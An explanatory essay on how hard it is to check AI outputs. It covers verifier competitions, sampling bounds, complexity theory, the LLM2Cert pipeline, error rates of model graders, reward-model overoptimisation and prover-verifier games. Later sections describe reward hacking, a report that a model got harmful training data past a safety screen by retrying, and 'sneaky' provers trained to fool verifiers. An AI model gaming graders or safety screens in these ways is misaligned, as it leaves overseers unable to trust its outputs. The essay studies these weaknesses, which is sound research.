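Nine tools found all six counterexamples in 2026, but only three found all six proofs. Even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found every counterexample in both years.

The organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty does not always mean that a tool accepted a bad certificate. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

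A second benchmark tests Lyapunov functions for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, on randomly chosen rings of states between two values of V. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool produced a proof. The time limits averaged less than half a minute.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The quadrotor network has 275 parameters, while α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties it was given for an image classifier with 138 million. Those properties concern limited changes to particular images, whereas a certificate must hold over a whole region of states.

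Verifiers have become much faster. One old benchmark consists of 186 checks on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Originally, these checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check.

Vibecheck came second overall in 2026, just behind α,β-CROWN. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It was one of five tools without a penalty in the main track, but the competition can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample.

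ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about two vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported them for 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most questions for which an attack program could find one. ACT may have a better method for these networks or it may have a bug, and these results don't show which.

Another benchmark addresses this by hiding counterexamples in the networks. In 2025 all 50 of its questions had one, yet NeuralSAT claimed to prove that 12 had none, CORA claimed the same for 18, and both earned points for these claims. The main rules counted a counterexample only if it worked exactly on the organisers' machine, and rounding can make one that lies close to the limit fail. When the organisers allowed an error of one millionth, NeuralSAT's total number of penalties rose by 12 and CORA's by 18.

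Both competition reports state a long-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs.

### Sampling in place of proof

If a proof would take too long, engineers can test the certificate at random states instead. If a certificate breaks its conditions on at least 1% of states, the chance that it passes at 459 independent random states is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1%. So if a certificate fixed before testing passes all 459 tests, we can be 99% confident that it fails on less than 1% of states.

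The calculation is the same for two state variables or sixty, which is the main advantage of sampling. But a region that takes up only 1% of the volume can still be wide. In a six-dimensional cube, it could be a smaller cube nearly half as wide in every direction.

The system may also be likely to visit the bad states. In the linear example, the candidate V = x² + 2.24y² is slightly wrong, since the weight on y² has to exceed 2.25. V rises where x/y is between 1.4 and 1.6, a wedge that covers about 2% of directions from the origin. Fifty random directions would miss this wedge 37% of the time. But x/y increases at a steady rate of 3 along every trajectory on which y is not zero, so every such trajectory that starts with x/y below 1.4 crosses the wedge. The certificate therefore fails for about 82% of starting directions, which either lie in the wedge or lead into it.

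Testing whole trajectories avoids this mismatch. If the conditions hold along 459 simulated trajectories from random starting states, one can be 99% confident that they will hold along more than 99% of new ones. But checking the same simulations directly for crashes would give the same guarantee for the same length of time, without a certificate.

The figure of 459 also assumes that the candidate was fixed before the tests. A learner with access to the test states can train until it passes at all of them. Even if the makers use fresh states for every candidate, they still have to allow for repeated attempts. They need 688 states for each of ten candidates to keep the total risk at 1%.

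If the makers want to use the same samples for training and testing, they must allow for every candidate the learner could have chosen. A network with 50 weights and ten possible values for each has 10⁵⁰ settings. With about 12,000 samples, it is unlikely that any setting passes on every sample but fails on more than 1% of all cases. *Data-driven certificates* likewise guarantee, with high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but a small share of cases drawn in the same way as the samples.

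A learner can satisfy such a guarantee and still end with a false certificate. Each counterexample in the wedge pushes the weight on y² closer to 2.25 and makes the wedge narrower, until random states no longer land in it. Random checks are much more powerful when the claim is written so that any error shows up in many places, as in some interactive proofs, but ordinary certificates aren't written this way.

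The competition results show how often sampling misses real counterexamples. SobolBox spreads test inputs evenly and then searches near the inputs that gave the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report a proof, though its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it received 55 penalties under the strict rule for counterexamples and 437 when the organisers allowed an error of one millionth. It did worst on the networks built from 3-SAT problems, with 33 penalties and no correct proofs, because the counterexamples in those networks are isolated points that random inputs almost never hit.

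The competition could even reward a tool for giving only probabilistic guarantees, as NNV's method for larger networks does. In 2025, NNV reported 190 proofs on 200 questions about image classifiers and took first place under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples on the same questions, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. When the organisers allowed the small error, NNV received 19 penalties and fell to last place.

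## How much easier checking is than finding

A common argument for dividing the work between a learner and a verifier is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check, but less clearly true of a neural certificate. In the satellite tests, ordinary verification ran for two hours on one eight-layer barrier network without reaching a result.

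The *gap* between finding and checking is the difference between the work it takes to produce a correct answer and the work it takes to confirm someone else's. Its size depends largely on what comes with the answer.

### Witnesses, universal claims and proofs

A solution to a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses is a list of 100 values, each true or false. A program can check a list by putting its values into the clauses, which takes at most 1,200 lookups. Finding a solution by trying every list could take 40 trillion years at a billion lists a second. Modern solvers are usually far faster, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every 3-SAT problem.

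A solution of this kind is a *witness*, a single object that settles the question by substitution. It can do so because the claim is only that something exists:

there is an x such that φ(x) is true.

A neural certificate is different because the claim has two layers:

there are weights w such that, for every state x, the conditions hold at x.

Once the learner proposes weights w, the verifier doesn't have to find any, but it still has to check that they work for every state. In the linear example with V = x² + c·y², the state (1, 1) is a counterexample to c = 1, since anyone can substitute it and see that V rises, but no single state can confirm that c = 3 works.

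A written proof makes checking easy again. For c = 3, the sum of squares given earlier is such a proof, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying it out. But now someone has to find the numbers in that formula as well as c. For longer arguments, a proof kernel such as Lean's also saves the verifier work by requiring more from whoever writes the proof.

| | Satisfying assignment | Neural certificate | Certificate with a formal proof |
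|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier receives | Values of the variables | Weights of a network | A formula and every step of a proof |
| What it must do | Substitute the values | Rule out a violation at every state | Check each step |
| How the work grows | With the number of clauses | Exponentially, in the worst case | With the length of the proof |
| What a rejection means | These values fail | This candidate fails, or the verifier could not decide | This proof fails |

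No rejection in the last row proves that the original claim is false. Lecture slides from Stanford explain that verifiers in general may reject because the claim is false or because the evidence for a true claim is wrong.

### What complexity theory supports

NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that are quick to check. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some of these problems are hard to solve. People often cite it as evidence that checking is easier than finding, but it gives no reason to expect checking to be easy for problems outside NP.

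For a computer chip, which has finitely many states, checking whether a given certificate is valid is a problem in co-NP, the mirror image of NP. If the certificate is invalid, there is a witness that proves it and can be checked quickly, namely a counterexample. Finding a valid certificate is harder still, because the learner needs weights for which no counterexample exists. If P equalled NP, both tasks would be quick for certificates of moderate size. A fast method for finding witnesses would find a counterexample if one existed, and it could be used again to search for the weights.

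Formal proofs don't always avoid the difficulty. Most complexity theorists expect that, in any proof system, some true claims that no counterexample exists have no short proof, so the kernel would have too many steps to check.

Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026. They also report that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP, and that even a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

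Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published an AI-found proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square grid of numbers much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid must grow faster than any fixed power of n, while the determinant needs far fewer. Aaronson now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. An Oxford researcher quoted by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* thinks such a proof will still take new methods.

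Another conjecture about the size of the gap has turned out to be false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) was the claim that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found refutation with a Lean proof, and Anthropic followed with its own. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial in the size of the problem multiplied by

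2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every positive c. But the factor shrinks very slowly, and with base 2 logarithms it is still 0.97 for a million variables. The constant hidden by the O notation may also make the exponent larger.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for it to do anything faster. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a simpler, 18-page proof.

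Szeider also confirmed that the statement OpenAI proved in Lean is a correct version of the result, though with a slightly weaker bound. A person had to do this because Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its statement, not whether the statement is the one people wanted.

The refutation leaves P versus NP open, since the new running time is still far above any polynomial. Fortnow adds that it gives no new results for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve. Those conclusions may still be true, but the arguments from ETH no longer support them.

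*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) proves one gap between finding and checking for programs. It compares a verifier, which receives a program and a claim about it, with an *analyser*, which has to produce the claim itself. An analyser can always do a verifier's job by producing its own claim and checking whether that implies the one in question.

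A verifier is easy to turn into an analyser if there are finitely many possible claims. The analyser tries the verifier on each claim and combines all those it accepts. But suppose the possible claims are "the output never exceeds n", for every whole number n, and "there may be no limit". Trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will find a limit if the verifier accepts one. If it never does, the search goes on forever, because no number of rejections shows that every later claim will be rejected too. Cousot and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this problem for any infinite set of claims.

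Their theorem concerns what is possible in principle and ignores running time. A network with 50 weights and ten possible values for each has 10⁵⁰ settings. Because that number is finite, finding the right setting is no harder than checking it by this standard, even though nobody could try them all.

### A language model as the learner

LLM2Cert gives a more practical measure of the gap. Cao and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to propose each certificate as a formula, along with a controller if the system needs one. Their software then works as follows:

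1. It turns the certificate theorem into a list of *obligations*, one for each condition the candidate has to meet.
2. It tests the obligations on up to 5,000 sample states and sends any violations back to the model.
3. It routes each remaining obligation to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds, or straight to Lean.
4. If the solvers reach no definite answer, the model tries to write a Lean proof. It has up to six rounds and 15 minutes for each obligation.
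5. If an obligation fails or stays open, the model receives the evidence and proposes a new candidate. It can propose up to five within 40 minutes.

The earlier Lean example with a cosine shows the process in detail. The system is

dx/dt = y + u,  dy/dt = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v,

where the controller chooses u and v between −1 and 1. The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed

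u = −x/(1 + x²),  v = −y/(1 + y²),  B = x² + y² − 1.

Three of the four obligations are simple, and the solvers proved them. Neither control ever exceeds ½ in size. B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 at the start, and it is positive throughout the unsafe disc because every point there is at least 1.8 from the origin. (Cao and colleagues write B with the opposite sign.)

The fourth obligation is that B falls everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1, where B is zero. It falls there at the rate

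2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (0.2x² − 1.4)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y².

On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so the first two terms are at least x² and y², which add up to 1. The product xy lies between −½ and ½, and the bracket in front of it lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

This argument takes a minute or two to follow. In this case, proving the certificate correct was harder than finding it. The model's first formula for B was correct apart from a formatting error, but the one solver that could attempt the proof failed, and the model needed three tries to prove it.

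Cao and colleagues tested four versions of the system on their benchmark of 105 problems. The table shows how many each version verified.

| Version | Published systems (80) | Extended systems (11) | New systems (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Loop with solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Loop with Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full loop | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

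One attempt beats two of the loops, but Cao and colleagues measured it by counting the full-loop runs that succeeded without feedback, and those runs could use both solvers and Lean. They did not run the one-attempt version separately.

They also took the 81 certificates that had passed and checked them again with each method.

| Method | Polynomial systems proved (of 41) | Average time | Other systems proved (of 40) | Average time |
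|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers only | 41 | 1.7 s | 18 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 s | 34 | 638 s |
| Both | 41 | 2.5 s | 40 | 239 s |

The bottom row is perfect because the test used only certificates that the combination had already proved. The solvers proved 58 of the 81 certificates with 30 seconds per obligation, and only one more with 15 minutes. Lean was slow but could handle sines, cosines and other functions that the solvers couldn't. Its times include the model's search for a proof, so they mostly reflect the time spent finding proofs rather than checking them.

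Most of the failures also occurred at the proof stage. Of the 24 systems that the full loop left unresolved, six never had a readable candidate and the other 18 reached the Lean stage. Some of those 18 candidates may have been correct, but at least three were not, since the software confirmed that they violated another condition.

The earlier sections showed that counterexamples help a learner find certificates. Error messages do the same for proofs. Cao and colleagues took 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed and compared three kinds of feedback:

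- When the model learned only that the proof had failed, it repaired 1 of the 26.
- With the compiler's full output, it repaired 17.
- With a structured report, it repaired 21. The report gave the type of error, its location and what remained to be proved, plus any library lemmas that matched a name the model had got wrong.

Most of the gain came from having any diagnosis at all. The structured report's advantage over the raw output may be smaller than it looks, because the 26 obligations came from systems where the full loop, which uses structured reports, had already repaired at least one proof.

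Cao and colleagues also tested five older tools on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of the tools could handle. The tools verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of these still counted as verified under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four had only a δ-sat answer, and four had sum-of-squares certificates that failed a stricter recheck. The eight certificates may still be valid, but nobody has proved that they are. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51, though it missed two that an older tool had verified.

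Some of this success may come from memorization, because most of the benchmark comes from published work and the model's training data may have included certificates for those systems. The model did worse on the 14 new systems, verifying 57% of them compared with 83% of the published ones. But the new systems are also harder, with five to ten variables each.

Systems of that size were rare before. Cao and colleagues started from 233 published test cases, of which 29 had at least five variables. Only seven of the 29 remained after they removed duplicates and systems that only looked large, for instance because someone had added variables that had no effect on the rest.

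### The dispute over outsourcing research

Some researchers hope to have AI systems do much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would then have to evaluate the results. Alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluating academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces much of his long-running disagreement with Paul Christiano to how much easier checking is than finding. By his account, Christiano thinks delegation can work because checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks people often can't tell good work from bad, even when they are paying for it.

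Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary household goods. Wentworth expects that a close study of any of them, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, will usually reveal flaws that the buyer never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects AI-produced alignment research to go wrong in the same way, with important flaws that nobody knows to look for.

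Software is a harder case for Christiano's side. A customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor wants to know that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Formal verification could help in principle, but Wentworth argues that writing down exactly what the customer wants can take as much work as writing the code, and that the customer may not know what they want.

The claim that code has no security hole, like the claim that a certificate is valid, is about every possible input. But the claim "this input steals the password file" comes with a witness, the input itself, and anyone can check the claim by running that input on a test machine. The customer can therefore delegate the search for holes to a second contractor, or a second AI system, and check each reported hole without being able to find it.

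This helps a great deal, but finding and fixing ten holes doesn't prove there isn't an eleventh. The customer has an attack program instead of an exhaustive verifier, so it has the same problem as the developers who rely on adversarial training.

The customer can also send back anything that is hard to follow and ask for something simpler. A sound verifier likewise rejects whatever it can't prove, and when it rejects good work, only time is lost. One reader who replied to Wentworth points out that this strategy protects a reviewer who is unsure, but not one who is confident and has overlooked something. According to another reply, writing code can be easier than checking someone else's, because authors can stay within what they understand.

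Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, avoids a general answer and sorts tasks by how they compare:

- *Easier to check than to do.* A Sudoku is one example. Another is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which anyone can try out.
- *About the same.* Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them.
- *Harder to check than to do.* Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

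The website example also shows that the difficulty of checking depends on the claim. A visitor can easily see that the photos load, but can't see whether private messages are safe from every possible attack, which is very hard to check.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a programming problem. Someone has to prepare these in advance, but they can then be used to check every later solution. The Lean proofs of the certificate theorems in LLM2Cert are a similar kind of preparation.

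Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the more easily AI systems learn it. The tasks best suited to learning have objectively right answers, solutions that can be ranked, and a check that is fast, accurate and able to handle many solutions at once. If Wei is right, AI systems will improve fastest at work that people can already check. Much alignment research does not fit this description, though some does. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some kinds are easier to evaluate than others, and that the easier kinds are the most promising to automate.

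Faster checking can't solve the problem in Wentworth's refrigerator example. No one can write a formula that is true exactly when a refrigerator is the best choice for a particular buyer, because buyers don't know their own long-term values well enough. Wentworth concludes that the problem is outside NP. A reply to the essay puts it better by saying that the question isn't yet a computational problem. Complexity theory compares finding and checking only after someone has specified what counts as a right answer, so it can't settle a dispute about work that has no specification.

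The two sides also defend claims of different strength. A buyer who misses a flaw in a refrigerator shows that checking is not easy, but it may still be much easier than building a refrigerator, which is enough to make buying one worthwhile. The weaker claim, that checking is easier, is enough to justify delegating work whose mistakes come to light and can be corrected. It isn't enough if a single missed flaw could be disastrous, as with a method for controlling a powerful AI system. People then need to be able to find the flaw, however much harder it would have been to do the research themselves.

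## When the verifier is a trained model or a person

Essays, legal answers, proofs in ordinary English and most code have no sound verifier, so people use substitutes. A programmer runs a set of tests, a company trains a model to grade answers, or a person reads and judges the work. Any of these may accept a wrong answer, and the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its *false acceptance rate*.

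The rate at which a verifier accepts wrong candidates depends on where those candidates come from. A grader that accepts 5% of students' mistakes may accept a much larger share of a language model's mistakes, because the model's are written in fluent prose.

The learner also learns less from a rejection. A trained grader returns a criticism, such as "step 4 assumes that the function is continuous", rather than a counterexample that anyone can confirm. The criticism may point to a real gap, or the problem may have stated that the function is continuous. Someone has to check, and a learner that acts on a mistaken criticism can make a right answer wrong.

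### Retrying until an answer passes

A verifier that accepts only 5% of wrong answers can still be unreliable if the learner retries until something passes. Suppose a problem is too hard for the learner, so that every attempt is wrong, and the verifier errs independently each time. The chance that it rejects 60 attempts in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the learner has about a 95% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 60 tries. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the learner needs about 300 tries for the same chance, which is still few for a computer. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so extra retries only take more time.

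Learners usually face problems of mixed difficulty. Suppose there are 100 problems, half of them easy and half too hard for the learner. The learner gets an easy problem right on 90% of its tries and never gets a hard one right. The verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Tries allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
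|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 10 | 49.7 | 20.3 | 29% |
| 60 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 49% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. Extra tries soon stop helping on the easy problems, and after that they only produce more wrong answers that pass on the hard problems. An answer that passes on the fortieth try therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the first.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in code. They ran a much larger set of hidden tests on programs that had passed the standard tests of the HumanEval benchmark. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also converted the numbers to integers, and it passed the standard tests because they contained only integers.

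The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the hidden tests. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of tries if a wrong program is four times as bad as a right one is good. It was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing was free. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help.

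The figure of 60 tries is based on each attempt being independent of the others. If the learner repeats the same mistake and the verifier always gives it the same verdict, retrying makes no difference. But a learner that uses each rejection to adjust its next attempt may need far fewer than 60. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that a model could get harmful training data past a safety screen given enough attempts.

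### How often graders are wrong

Models that grade written proofs are a good test case because experts can mark the same proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems, using a reference solution for each. Human experts had passed 34% of the attempts. On a sample of 200, the best of the three agreed with the experts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost far more.

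*Beyond Case Law* (2026) provides an example outside mathematics. Its judge, also a language model, graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, 72% of which human raters considered correct. The published figures from the two papers imply these error rates:

| Work and grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, Gemma-4-31B | 27.7% | 4.7% | 36.0% |
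| Proofs, GPT-OSS-120B | 18.2% | 11.1% | 28.4% |
| Proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.5% | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| Proofs, majority of the three | 16.2% | 8.8% | 25.6% |
| Proofs, all three must accept | 6.8% | 22.3% | 14.5% |
| Legal answers, one judge | 3.2% | 15.0% | 1.4% |

The last column depends on how many of the submitted answers were right. The legal judge's figure is only 1.4% partly because most of the answers it received were right. If only 10% had been right and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, about a quarter of the answers it accepted would have been wrong.

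The table also shows that a second and third grader can add little. All three proof graders accepted the same 45 of the 659 bad proofs. If their mistakes were independent, they would all have accepted only about 3 (0.5%). Some bad proofs convince every grader, and some are borderline, since a proof that the experts scored 5 out of 7 counts as bad.

Repeating one grader has the same limitation. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review each solution eight times and accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. If each review had an independent 50% chance of missing an error, all eight would miss it only once in 256 cases. But eight reviews by one model are likely to miss the same kinds of errors. The rule can also reject correct proofs. If each review wrongly objected to 5% of them, eight independent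 reviews would reject about a third.

Some graders accept most invalid solutions. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick had a false positive rate of 74.8% when measured against human experts' verdicts. The paper also cites earlier research in which model judges accepted over 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If half the solutions are correct, approval from such a judge raises the chance that a solution is correct from 50% to only about 56%.

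A grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on single answers, because its errors partly cancel out in an average. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic proof grader whose average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' marks at 0.93 and 0.96. The paper still recommends that people check individual proofs.

### People as verifiers

Human verdicts are the standard in all these comparisons, but people also miss errors. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared graduate assistants, undergraduate assistants and a language model on the same student proofs. The graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of the solution 87% of the time, and when they disagreed, it was often because one had overlooked a mistake. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. It often found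 the real mistakes in the disputed proofs but marked them more harshly.

This suggests using a model to point out possible errors and leaving the verdict to a person. A criticism that names a line and a reason is much easier to check than a whole proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a summary of each proof for the human judges, with instructions not to give a verdict. The paper raises the concern that the summaries might pull the judges towards the model's opinion, but the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often after they started receiving the summaries as before. This is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't measure how many more errors the judges found.

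People can't read everything, so they also need to know which answers to check. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) passed one model's answer to a second model and calculated the probability the second model assigned to each word. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigned "1942" a low probability, which flagged the answer as a likely error.

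This method gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one 73% of the time on average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The second model did not have to be stronger, since pairs of similar size but from different families could work well. The method did worse on school mathematics, at about 65% to 70% for the pairs Gorbett and Jana highlight. It can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it can't detect a mistake that both models would make.

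### Can models check what they can't produce?

Delegating work to a model is more attractive if a weaker model can check it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a clear case in which models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start) without learning to produce them. The problem is in NP because a route can be checked quickly and, if valid, proves that a cycle exists.

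A factual answer comes with nothing a model can use to check it, so a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't work out whether a proposed date is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models do verify facts better than they produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. This may explain why earlier researchers found no gap between the two abilities on a set of factual questions. The paper also cites research on other tasks in which models produced answers better than they verified them.

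The gap also depends on what the checker receives. The proof graders in Grayzel's study had a reference solution. Grayzel cites a similar study without one, in which inexpensive judges were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

### Training against a learned verifier

Unlike retrying, training changes the learner so that it produces more of whatever the verifier accepts. AI developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to get high scores from it. They also train models against learned safety verifiers. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model trained partly against a safety verifier that was 86% accurate on the lab's own test set, so it misjudged about one answer in seven.

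*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of what happens when a learner is optimized against a trained reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then selected or trained for a high proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

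The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is *overoptimisation*. When the learner writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the learner would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies do better. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = ¼, for instance, it peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

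For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse among the unusual answers that strong selection finds. Random error alone would not make it fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and the gold score and the noise both followed a bell curve, the gold score would keep rising, on average half as fast as the proxy score.

More human feedback delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain of roughly

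σ√(2·min(K, log M)),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. If comparisons are what limits the gain, doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow only as fast as log M.

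In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score followed this curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or its square root fitted badly. As in the 2022 study, the gold standard was a model.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of short stories that reason before their verdict with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories at every size. But the verdict-only judges trained better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a larger gold judge.

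Training had improved one reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writer trained with this judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that another writer reached with the untrained judge. The judge types are hard to compare because Raychev and colleagues trained them by different methods. A follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. Increasing the judge's size helped, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

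*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compares a sound verifier with a learned one by using each to select programs. Each task was to find a four-step arithmetic program that gives the right outputs on eight inputs. The sound verifier ran each program. The learned verifier predicted a program's score from its operations and their order, after training on 1,000 scored examples per task. A random program scored 0.08 on average. Picking the best of 2,048 programs with the sound verifier raised this to 0.83. With the learned verifier, the true score peaked when picking from around 512 programs, then fell to 0.10 as the number grew.

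In a larger set of programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of collapsing. Retraining the verifier on what the selected programs actually did also helped. In a reinforcement-learning test, a fixed reward model led to a 90% fall in the true score, while one retrained on outcomes for 10% of the answers kept the true score about six times higher. This reverses the roles in CEGIS, because the verifier learns from its own failures. Such retraining requires real outcomes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that repeated retraining on human feedback brings diminishing gains.

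### Prover-verifier games

Developers can train a model to look for the verifier's weaknesses instead of waiting for a learner to find them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. The learner, which they call the *prover*, was a model from the GPT-4 family. The verifier was a much smaller model, typically trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation.

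They wanted a verifier that accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write. "Correct" here means that the final answer is right, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number counts as correct. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
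2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that scored well with the verifier. The sneaky prover earned one for incorrect solutions that scored well.

A round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to reach that point. Kirchner and colleagues also trained three separate attackers against each verifier. After the first round, none could beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still beat the smaller verifiers until the fifth round. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a sneaky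 prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

The researchers also wanted solutions that people could check, so they gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When they trained a prover only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors' accuracy fell. With the game, solutions that convinced a small model also tended to convince the contractors, whether the solutions were right or wrong. As the rounds went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

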